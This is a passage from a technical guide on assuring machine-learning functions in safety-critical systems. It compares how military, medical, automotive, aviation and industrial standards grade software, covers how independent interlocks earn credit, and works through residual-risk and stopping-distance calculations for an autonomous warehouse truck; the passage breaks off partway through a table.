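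*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) applies the scheme to a hypothetical network that helps a tanker aircraft refuel another in flight. The network finds the receiving aircraft in camera images and draws a box around it. The safety assessment assigns the network level D, and one resulting requirement is that its safety effects be no worse than Minor. This requirement also constrains the rest of the refuelling system, because if a misplaced box could drive the refuelling boom into the other aircraft, the Minor classification would not hold, however well the developers carried out the level D tasks.

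### Medical software

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes. Since its 2015 amendment, engineers choose the class by assuming that the software will fail and then considering how far measures outside it would reduce the risk. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk remaining after those measures is acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and in class C when it is death or serious injury.

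A learned function that sets the dose on an infusion pump would start in class C, because a large error could kill the patient. If a separate hardware limiter restricted any overdose to one that causes brief dizziness, the function would move to class B, or to class A if the remaining risk is acceptable. The external measure can also be a healthcare procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose against the prescription. Unlike the military order of preference, the classification rule does not rank a hardware device above a human check, but the manufacturer still has to show that the procedure makes the risk acceptable.

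### When each scheme counts people and devices

All these schemes can take account of human intervention before they produce a grade. They differ more in when they count a separate device:

| Scheme | A person who could intervene | A separate safety device |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Counts during grading, through the control category | Counts during grading, through the control category |
| IEC 61508 | Counts during grading, as a chance to avoid harm or as a separate measure | Counts before the remaining function gets its level |
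| ISO 13849 | Counts during grading, mainly as the endangered person's chance of escape | Takes over the graded function and must meet its level |
| ISO 26262 | Counts during grading, through controllability | Counts after grading if it is part of the graded system |
| Aircraft | Counts during grading, through the effect on a crew that can respond | Can count after the failure condition is classified, when engineers assign levels to parts |
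| IEC 62304 | Counts before the final class, if outside the software | Counts before the final class, if outside the software |

The timing matters because engineers can accidentally count the same person twice. In the cruise-control example, the driver's ability to brake has already reduced the grade from D to C. A developer who later lists the driver as an independent interlock and asks for another reduction is counting the same reaction again. A built-in radar monitor has not yet been counted, because ISO 26262 grades the hazard as though the vehicle's own safety mechanisms were absent. Developers may then be able to split the resulting level between the learned function and the monitor.

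The table also combines people with very different roles. ISO 13849 mainly covers whether the picker can escape. A remote supervisor with a stop button may help her, but that depends on what he can see and how quickly he reacts, and evidence that pickers are agile does not establish either.

### Why levels do not translate between schemes

LaRue and Ruiz (2025) note in their SAE International paper, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, that the risk levels of the automotive and military standards do not directly align. This is because the two standards can rank the same failures in opposite orders, not just because one uses letters and the other uses numbers.

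ISO 26262 can require more for a fault that could break someone's wrist than for one that could kill, if the fatal fault is dangerous only in a rare situation. Suppose a fault in a car could kill someone only while the car is being towed, and the driver could do nothing about it. Its ratings are S3, E1 and C3, which total 7, so the hazard is ASIL A. A second fault arises in everyday driving and leaves the driver equally helpless, but could at worst break someone's wrist. Its ratings are S1, E4 and C3, which total 8, so the hazard is ASIL B.

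MIL-STD-882E grades software without regard to exposure. If nothing else can intervene, the fatal fault gets index 1 and the wrist injury, which is Marginal, gets index 3, so the standard requires more for the fatal fault. A conversion table that matched higher ASILs with more demanding indices would misclassify at least one of these faults.

Standards can also use the same severity term differently. A single death is Catastrophic under the military standard, but in civil aviation a failure that kills one passenger may be Hazardous, which leads to level B instead of A. Safety integrity levels and performance levels are easier to compare because both limit dangerous failures per hour. A SIL 2 device and a performance level d device have the same limits, but their developers may not have done the same software work.

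LaRue and Ruiz observe that the military standard gives little guidance on which mitigation strategies or analyses suit each level of risk. For electrical and electronic systems, they propose taking these from the automotive standard, ISO 26262. A military programme would still grade its software with the military tables rather than convert the automotive grades. It could then use the automotive analyses as evidence if it explained how they met its own requirements.

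### Usage levels and technology classes for AI

The civil schemes, like the military one, assign the same grade whether a person wrote the function's rules or a network learned them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, adds a classification for AI. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

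The first part of the classification is the usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The truck examples here are not from the report. They assume that the scanner performs the safety function, except at level A1.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Truck example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Operates in the safety-relevant system and can make its decisions automatically | The camera network alone decides when to brake for people |
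| A2 | Operates in that system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network checks the scanner for signs of dirt |
| B1 | Helps only with development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to develop the scanner's stopping logic |
| B2 | Helps only with development, where no such decisions are possible | An AI tool helps to develop a fault display |
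| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The camera network brakes early, so the scanner has to act less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network counts parcels on a separate computer |

The second part is the technology class, which describes how far engineers can check the AI. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are insufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no sufficient methods are known. One component can contain technology from several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the deep-learning model itself is, according to the report, more likely to be class II or III.

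The two parts together determine what developers can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing concepts and additional requirements | No adequate set of methods known |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

Once the developer has added a scanner, the truck's network is at level C and no longer performs the safety function. But if its model is class III, the scheme still offers no accepted way to assure it. The developer would need to find additional methods that justify class II, or separate the network so completely that it qualifies for level D.

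The boundary between levels C and D can be hard to draw, as in the case of a hydrogen-refuelling design. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can use the forecast to act before the concentration becomes flammable. If it becomes flammable, a conventional shutdown system closes the valves without using the AI's output. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because it is not part of the shutdown function and cannot prevent the shutdown.

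However, the forecast is meant to make shutdowns less frequent, and the technical report's example of level C is AI that increases or decreases how often a safety system has to act. On that reading, the forecasting system belongs in level C. A wrongly reassuring forecast could also lead to more shutdowns, because operators would miss the chance to act early.

At level D, developers can use existing standards even for a class III model, and the model may continue learning during operation. At level C, the model may learn only during development, and there is no accepted route for a class III model. The choice of letter could also change the level required of the shutdown system. In the earlier hydrogen example, suppose the forecasts prevented nine out of ten flammable leaks. The shutdown would then have to act once in 50 years instead of once in 5, its permitted failure probability would rise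 to 0.025, and SIL 1 would be enough. A developer who accepted that reduction would be relying on the AI for safety. Flehmig and colleagues do not claim the reduction, and they keep the shutdown system as the final protection.

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, criticises the classification for ignoring the actual risk of the whole system. A network that decides when to stop a small packing machine and one that decides when to shut down a chemical reactor could both be A1. The objection is sound if someone uses the classification to decide how safe a function must be, but the SIL or performance level already sets that requirement. Engineers also need the AI classification because it helps to determine whether known methods can meet the requirement.

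TR 5469 describes its classification as an example and imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project record from the German standards body DIN, gives Part 1 the title "Requirements" and says that developers should use it with the applicable functional-safety standards. The British standards body, BSI, reports no change of scope from TR 5469.

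The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, ended on 11 April. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. Developers can use the drafts to prepare, but they cannot yet claim compliance with a published edition.

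### EASA's levels of AI authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how the system and its human user share the work. Its scale runs from AI that assists the user to AI that makes decisions nobody can override.

| Level | Relationship | Truck example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI augments what a person can perceive | It highlights people on the supervisor's video screen |
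| 1B | The AI helps a person make a decision | It recommends that the supervisor stop the truck |
| 2A | The AI cooperates by doing tasks the person has assigned | It slows the truck in aisles that the supervisor selects |
| 2B | The AI collaborates towards a shared goal, and the division of work can change | It and the supervisor take over parts of a route from each other |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | It brakes, and the supervisor can countermand it |
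| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | It brakes, and nobody can countermand it |

This scale measures authority, while the aircraft assurance level reflects the harm a failure could cause, so a function needs both grades. A function with a low AI level may still involve a severe hazard. For example, a network that only marks people on a remote supervisor's map belongs in level 1, even when the military standard gives it index 1. At the high end of the scale, an automatic stop that nobody can override may be safer than one that a hurried supervisor can cancel.

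The US Army uses the same six labels. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, Mutuel expects systems from level 1 to level 3A, but not level 3B, to seek release to soldiers. Mutuel also matches levels 2A to 3B with levels 2 to 5 of a separate military scale for joint command systems.

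The briefing contains no rule for converting an AI level into a military software control category, and a direct conversion would be unsafe. A 3A system has an override, but the person able to use it may not know when to do so, so the override alone does not justify moving the software out of control category 1. The Army office has begun adapting the grading in its software-safety regulation to AI. Mutuel also lists AI among the subjects for the planned revision F of MIL-STD-882.

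### European aviation rules still in preparation

EASA's published guidance for machine learning covers levels 1 and 2. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes advanced automation among the extensions the agency planned for 2024 to 2027. EASA is also turning the guidance into a regulatory framework. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* state that this work responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

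EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) says a second proposal would follow in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Until EASA makes that link, aircraft developers have proposed AI specifications but no settled account of how they fit each approval process.

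At the end of May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed only one public consultation opened that year, and it concerned aerodromes. EASA had therefore not yet published its second AI proposal. After publishing it, EASA would still have to consider the comments and complete the rulemaking before the rules could come into force.

A separate industry standard will describe how to develop and check machine-learning systems for aviation. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards organisation, calls it ED-324, and SAE International calls it ARP6983. De Cacqueray and colleagues report that it will initially cover supervised learning completed before the system enters service. It will assess learned components with existing safety processes, so it will not replace assurance levels A to E.

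The standard is running behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The standard's supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are targeted for June 2027.

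## Deciding how much credit an independent control earns

A standard gives credit for an interlock when it allows the learned function a less demanding category or a higher failure rate because the interlock can prevent the accident. The rules for giving this credit all depend on independence, which means that no single cause can disable both the learned function and its interlock.

### Splitting an automotive level

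ISO 26262 gives credit for a car's own safety mechanisms after grading the hazard, through a procedure called ASIL decomposition. Developers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and allocate these to separate elements, which they may then develop to lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) and the documentation of No Magic, a maker of modelling software, give three permitted splits of level D:

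- C(D) and A(D)
- B(D) and B(D)
- D(D) and QM(D)

QM stands for ordinary quality management. The letter in brackets is the level before the split, so an engineer working on the A(D) element knows that it protects against a level D hazard. Developers can split an element again, for example from C(D) into B(D) and A(D). If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each pair split directly from level D adds up to 4. Developers can use the sum to check a proposed split, but it does not prove that two level B elements fail together as rarely as one level D element fails.

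Suppose a car has a level D requirement to brake for pedestrians, and its developers back up the learned detector with a laser-based monitor. If they develop the monitor to level D, the detector needs only quality management. If they develop the monitor to level C, the detector must meet level A. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* gives three reasons for splitting a level, all of which could easily apply to a learned detector: a complex element may be unable to meet the original level, meeting it may cost too much, or the element may come from a supplier who did not follow ISO 26262.

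*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out two conditions for the split: each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. A radar that detects vehicles but often misses pedestrians fails the first condition, even if it has its own power supply and computer. If the elements are not independent enough, both keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The developers would then have two level D elements to assure instead of one.

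*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, explains that the method addresses systematic failures, which come from mistakes in requirements or design. The method does not lower the level that applies to random hardware failures. The paper also reports that companies do not always apply the method as intended. A learned detector's misses are closer to systematic failures, because the same image produces the same wrong answer each time.

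Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) contains the rule, a clause on dependent failures, and an annex on identifying them. ISO marked that edition for revision in July 2024, so an assessor should check which edition a project cites.

### Credit in aviation, industry and medicine

Aircraft engineers start from a failure set, the group of functions or components whose errors must combine to produce a particular failure condition. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites an example from ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. A system that needs level A can consist of a level C operational channel and a level A monitor.

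The revised guidelines, ARP4754A, turn such examples into general rules. If a Catastrophic failure condition requires errors in two independent members, developers may assign level A to one and level C to the other, or level B to both. Any further members also need at least level C. A learned function in this set can therefore drop from level A to level C but no lower, however good its monitor is. In a car, a learned function can drop to ordinary quality management if its monitor is developed to level D, the highest automotive level.

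IEC 61508 offers two ways to credit an independent control. In the first, a separate mechanism performs the whole safety function, and the learned function no longer counts as safety-related, provided its failures cannot cause a dangerous failure of the mechanism. In the second, developers combine two independent elements that each have the systematic capability for a given safety integrity level (SIL), and claim the next level up for the pair. Two SIL 2 elements could support SIL 3. The separate mechanism is usually the better choice for a learned function, because both elements of a pair must already meet a level, and developers seek credit because the learned function has difficulty meeting any level.

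Under IEC 62304, an outside measure that lowers a program's class, such as the infusion pump's dose limiter, can be an independent software system. That system's class then depends on the hazard it controls, so a software limiter that prevents a fatal overdose would start in class C.

### The burden moves to the interlock

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies the same reasoning to machine learning. It proposes a monitor outside the learned component that detects dangerous situations, then stops the component or substitutes a safe output. If the two are sufficiently independent, the monitor takes the SIL or ASIL first assigned to the learned component, and developers can treat the learned component as non-safety-related. In automotive terms, an ASIL D requirement is split into D(D) for the monitor and QM(D) for the learned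 component.

To justify the transfer, engineers must look for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both parts, and cascading failures, in which the failure of one part disables the other. A power cut that stops both computers is a common cause. A cascading failure could occur if the truck's network ran on the same processor as its monitor and took so much computing time that the monitor responded late.

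Morikawa and Matsubara also consider replacing the monitor with three or more differently designed networks. They find no general rule that lowers the level of each network after grading, apart from ASIL decomposition. Developers might therefore have to assure every network to the original level. Their paper compares design concepts and does not report an assessor accepting either one, but its treatment of the monitor agrees with the rules in the standards:

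| Scheme | Least demanding grade for a learned function that guards against the worst hazard | What the interlock needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | QM(D) | Level D |
| ARP4754A | Level C | Level A |
| IEC 61508 | Not safety-related | The full SIL |
| IEC 62304 | Class A | Class C, if it is software |
| MIL-STD-882E | Index 2, through control category 3 | Redundant, independent mechanisms, each with its own grade |

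The entry for MIL-STD-882E leaves aside the disputed use of control category 4 for potentially fatal hazards.

Transferring the required assurance level to an interlock is worthwhile if the interlock is easier to assure than the learned function. A program that stops the truck when a distance falls below 2.5 metres has a one-sentence requirement, and a reviewer can read all its code. A second neural network would have to meet the same assurance level and would face the same difficulties that prevented the first from meeting it.

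Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends a similar transfer for nuclear and other high-hazard systems. A conventional "Guardian Angel" system runs in parallel with the AI, and a switch transfers control to it when the risk rises. Valiaveedu argues that this reduces the need for detailed evaluation of the AI. The switch needs the same scrutiny as the conventional system, because the AI stays in control if the switch fails to operate.

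### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose a learned function makes dangerous errors at a rate of r per hour, where a dangerous error is one that will cause an accident unless the interlock acts. A fraction b of these errors occur in conditions that also defeat the interlock. In all other conditions, the interlock fails with probability p. The residual accident rate is:

r × (b + (1 − b) × p)

On the earlier assumptions, the truck's network fails to brake for a person about once in 100 hours, so r is 0.01 per hour. If the laser scanner fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, p is 0.001. If no condition makes both fail, b is 0 and the residual rate is 0.00001 per hour. That is one collision in 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous running.

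Now suppose 5% of the people the network misses are leaning out of shelf bays above the scanner's flat beam. With b at 0.05, the rate is 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.0005 per hour. The truck would hit someone about once every 12 weeks of continuous running. The scanner is as reliable as before, but the collision rate is about fifty times higher.

| Fraction b that defeats both | Collisions per hour if p = 0.001 | Collisions per hour if p = 0.0001 |
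|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.000011 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |
| 0.05 | 0.00051 | 0.00050 |

At b = 0.05, making the scanner ten times as reliable lowers the collision rate by less than 2%. Once b is much larger than p, a better device helps little, and the developers should instead address the conditions that defeat both safeguards. To keep collisions below one per million hours, b would have to be no more than 1 in 10,000, even if the scanner never failed.

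The formula covers only the learned function's errors. If the brakes fail, neither the network nor the scanner can stop the truck, so engineers must add the brake failure rate separately.

Multiplying failure probabilities without accounting for shared causes of failure can make an interlock look much more reliable than it is. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) checks control categories under MIL-STD-882E using fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to cause an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails and that each hardware mechanism fails with probability 0.0001. If two mechanisms fail independently, the probability that both fail is one in 100 million. If 1% of the first mechanism's failures came from a cause that also disabled the second, that probability would be about one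 in a million, a hundred times higher.

Smith's examples give that same product, one in 100 million, for both a category 2 and a category 3 design, so the number alone cannot determine the category. Fault trees are more useful for listing the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. An assessor can then check each combination for a shared cause.

Developers need a basis for the value of b. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume independent failures and to use experimental data on correlation where possible. For the truck, the developers could collect cases in which the network missed a person and check whether the scanner detected that person. This would measure the whole expression in brackets, b + (1 − b) × p.

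If the scanner succeeds on all n occasions, the 95% upper limit on that expression is about 3/n. The limit would be 0.05 after 60 misses and 0.001 after 3,000. If each truck had one miss every 100 hours, a hundred trucks would need about four months to produce 3,000. Staged trials with dummies would be quicker, but the engineers would choose the conditions, so the sample would omit any that nobody had thought of.

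### An interlock that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby review experiments in which programs written by separate teams did not fail independently, although developers have long hoped they would. One explanation is that some situations are harder to handle than others, whoever writes the program.

Suppose 1% of the truck's encounters with people are hard, perhaps because the light is poor, and two detectors each miss 10% of people in hard encounters and nobody in easy ones. Each detector then misses one person in 1,000 overall. Multiplying these two rates would give one encounter in a million in which both miss the person. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, even though neither detector affects the other.

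Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem for one kind of system, in which either of two channels can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults that could cause a critical failure, in which case it will never fail in that way. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, the backup is hard-wired, and either can shut down the reactor.

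Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the system must act. Let pB be the probability that B contains a fault. The argument then has three steps:

1. If B has no fault, the system cannot fail, because B will act even if A does not.
2. If B has a fault, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails. The probability of system failure is then no greater than the probability that A fails and B has a fault.
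3. A fault in B is a permanent feature of its design, which is either there on every demand or on none. For given values of pA and pB, knowing that B has a fault therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can be multiplied, so the system's failure probability is at most pA × pB.

The argument does not require the channels to fail independently. Hard demands may well cause both to fail, but step 2 already allows for the worst case. The drawback is that pB is the probability that the backup's design is faulty, rather than the fraction of demands on which the backup fails. If pB is 0.01, there is a 1% chance that every truck with that design has the same fault.

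Evidence for a low pB could include a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. If an assessment test reveals a critical failure, the claim of a low pB no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would require developers to replace the whole channel.

Assessors never know pA and pB exactly, and a single misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. For example, the developers may have written the wrong safety requirement for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both:

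C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessors' estimates when no such common cause exists. With C at 0.00001, PA at 0.001 and PB at 0.01, the result is about 0.00002, half of it from C. Improving both PA and PB to 0.0001 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001. This value of C matches a limit that UK civil nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious PB because assessors had no experience of estimating it.

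Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* addresses this problem of uncertain estimates. One of its results lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. They can then be only 85% confident in the much stronger claim that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

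For the truck, the camera network can be channel A and the scanner's short stopping program channel B. The network could not be channel B, because its developers know that it makes mistakes. The result also doesn't apply to a pair of networks, because nobody could credibly claim that either one is free of faults.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) addresses this limit in a design for driverless freight trains. It concludes that a single machine-learning detection channel cannot meet the SIL 3 failure rate. The design has two channels and reports an obstacle if either detects one. To make their failures independent, the paper recommends building one channel with conventional image processing instead of AI. Shared training data then can't cause both to fail, but conventional image processing can also fail, and fog could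 defeat both channels. The developers would still need to measure how often the channels fail together.

### Interlocks that check the wrong thing

A program can be free of faults and still fail to prevent an accident because it checks the wrong condition. The scanner's program may correctly stop the truck for every object in its beam, but the scanner does not detect a picker above the beam. Littlewood and Rushby treat this mismatch between the checked condition and the real danger as a question of reliability, because it is worse in some situations than in others. A low pB therefore does not justify a low b.

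An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 illustrates the problem. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

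Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers suppressed the alarm to avoid false warnings. A truck developer might be tempted to do the same if the scanner kept stopping the truck beside harmless pallets. Suppose the developer programs the truck to ignore the scanner whenever the network reports a clear aisle. Then every time the network misses a person and reports a clear aisle, the truck will also ignore the scanner, so b is close to 1 even though the scanner is separate hardware.

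False alarms can also be dangerous in themselves. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled rapidly. As its requirements specified, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a failed data connection. The aircraft's real roll triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

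Assessors have to consider the consequences of unnecessary interventions when deciding how good a monitor must be. In one of Littlewood and Rushby's examples, a monitor is useful even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a fault that makes it miss dangers. If a false alarm could cause serious harm, they suggest the chance of a fault that causes false alarms may need to be as low as 1 in a million, unless testing shows that such alarms would be rare. An unnecessary stop is much less dangerous for a warehouse truck than for an aircraft, but frequent stops give staff a reason to disable the interlock.

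### A test for the assessor

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recommend testing a safety claim by listing its "defeaters". These are reasons to believe that the claim is false (rebutting defeaters) or reasons to doubt it (undercutting defeaters). The claim here is that the interlock will still work when the learned function fails, and each question below is meant to find a defeater.

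The table applies the questions to two designs for the large truck. In the first, a conventional program running on its own processor checks the network's camera images for objects within 2.5 metres and cuts the drive power if it finds one. The second uses the laser scanner, which has its own power supply and wiring.

| Question | Program using the network's camera | Separate laser scanner |
|---|---|---|
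| Do they share a sensor? | Yes. Dirt on the lens can hide a person from both. | No. |
| Do they share data? | Yes. An error in the camera's calibration distorts both results. | No, if the scanner's stopping zone does not depend on the truck's speed reading. |
| Do they share power? | Partly. The camera has one supply. | No. |
| Do they share requirements? | Yes. Both assume that the truck can stop in 2 metres. | Yes. Both assume that the truck can stop in 2 metres. |
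| Do the same operating conditions defeat both? | Yes. Darkness and glare affect both. | Sometimes. Thick dust could affect both, and the beam misses people above it. |
| Is there time to act? | Yes, if the program judges distance correctly. | Yes, at the assumed stopping distance. |
| Is there a safe state? | Usually. The truck can stand still unless it blocks a fire exit. | Usually. The truck can stand still unless it blocks a fire exit. |
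| Is it easy to bypass? | Yes, if staff can change a software setting. | It depends on who holds the override key. |

The shared camera is a rebutting defeater. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a corrupted camera signal could make two networks fail together. The truck's program can detect a missing image and stop the truck, so a power cut to the camera is manageable. A dark or smeared image is more dangerous because it may look like an empty aisle.

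If 30% of the network's dangerous misses came from poor images, b would be at least 0.3, and the collision rate would be about 0.003 per hour, or one collision every two weeks of continuous operation. An assessor should give this design no credit. Under the automotive rule, both parts would keep the original level. Under MIL-STD-882E, the network's function would stay in control category 1, because nothing independent can intervene when the image is poor.

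The laser scanner passes the questions about sensors and power, but the shared stopping distance is still a problem. If a wet floor increases that distance to 3 metres, a scanner that reacts at 2.5 metres will be too late. The developers could measure braking on the wettest floor they intend to allow and enlarge the scanner's zone to match. Dark overalls can make a person hard to detect in a camera image, and they also reflect less laser light. This possible shared weakness is an undercutting defeater until the assessor has checked the scanner's minimum reflectance rating against the pickers' clothing.

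No scanner can stop the truck in time if a picker steps out 1 metre ahead, because the truck needs 2 metres to stop. The company would have to reduce the truck's speed or keep people out of the aisle while it passes.

The truck's safe state also makes the interlock's function simpler than it would be in some vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that ISO 26262 is based on a tacit assumption that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. An automated car in fast traffic has to keep steering and braking after a fault, so an interlock that cut its power would not earn credit.

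The scanner's remaining large weakness is that it can miss people leaning above the beam, which puts b at 0.05. If the company closed off the shelf fronts and brought b down to 0.001, the collision rate would fall from about 0.0005 to 0.00002 per hour. Bypassing could still undo much of that improvement. If staff then switched the scanner off for 1% of the time (less than 15 minutes a day), p would rise from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the collision rate would be six times higher. Staff are also most likely to switch it off in crowded aisles, where it stops the truck most often and the truck is most likely to meet a person.

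## Building hardware interlocks and simple software monitors

An interlock that is independent of the learned function must still work when needed. The simplest interlocks contain no software, and their designers worry mostly about what happens when a part breaks.

### Hardware interlocks and safe failure

Designers usually wire the truck's bumper switch so that current flows through the closed switch whenever the truck is moving, and holds the brakes off against a spring. Pressing the bumper interrupts the current, and the spring applies the brakes. A broken cable, a loose connector or a dead battery also interrupts the current and stops the truck, so the interlock fails to a safe state. If pressing the bumper instead closed a circuit to stop the motor, a broken cable would disable the switch, and nobody would notice the fault until the truck hit someone.

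Other devices follow the same principle, but each can also fail dangerously:

| Device | What it does | A safe failure | A dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit switch | Cuts power when a moving part reaches a set position | A cable breaks and the machine stops | The contacts weld together and never open |
| Laser scanner | Stops the machine when an object enters a protective field | A self-test fails and the output switches off | A person is outside the plane of the beam |
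| Force limiter, such as a slipping clutch | Lets the drive slip above a set force | The clutch wears and slips too early | Rust seizes the clutch |
| Relief valve | Releases pressure when it overcomes a spring | The spring weakens and the valve opens too early | Deposits hold the valve shut |

Whether a failure is safe depends on the system in which it occurs. A relief valve that opens early is harmless on a compressed-air tank, but on a chlorine tank it releases toxic gas.

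Another kind of interlock makes two actions mutually exclusive. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), gives the example of a lift that cannot move while its door is open, and whose door cannot open while it is moving. A similar interlock could prevent the truck from driving while its forks are raised.

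Welded contacts produce no warning, so staff have to test for them. If a device fails dangerously at a constant rate λ and staff test it every T hours, it will be in a failed state for roughly λT/2 of the time. For a switch that fails once in 100,000 hours, a test every 1,000 hours gives a failure probability of 0.005. A daily test reduces it to about 0.0001. At this failure rate, meeting the earlier figure of 0.001 for the scanner would require a test every 200 hours, so that figure depends on the maintenance schedule as well as the device.

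A force limiter can make contact harmless if the machine is light and slow. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) allowed a robot arm to strike a person's hand with up to 0.265 joules if the hand could move away, and 0.014 joules if the arm could trap it. The truck carries 3,000 joules at top speed, and would have to travel at less than 2 centimetres per second to stay below 0.265 joules. These limits apply to one robot's gripper, so they show only the scale of the problem. Still, no force limiter could make the truck's impact harmless at a useful speed, so the truck has to stop before it touches anyone.

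### Sizing the protective field

A scanner's protective field has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance. At speed v, with response time t and braking deceleration a, that distance is:

v × t + v² / (2a)

The response time covers the scanner, the relay and the brakes. The earlier examples assumed half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the developers reduce the response time to 0.3 seconds, but find that tall loads slide off under hard braking and limit braking to 1 metre per second squared. A truck travelling at 2 metres per second then covers 0.6 metres before the brakes take hold and another 2 metres while braking, so the field must be at least 2.6 metres long. With the earlier field of 2.5 metres, the truck would still be moving at about 0.45 metres per second when it reached the person.

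The calculation needs margins. If worn brakes slow the truck at only 0.8 metres per second squared, braking takes 2.5 metres instead of 2. A scanner that misjudges distance by up to 0.1 metres adds another 0.1, which brings the field to 3.2 metres. The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. The truck takes 2.3 seconds to stop, so a picker walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 2.3 metres in that time. To stop before they met, the truck would need a field of 4.9 metres, even without the other margins.

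Speed matters more than response time because braking distance grows with its square:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Minimum field (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
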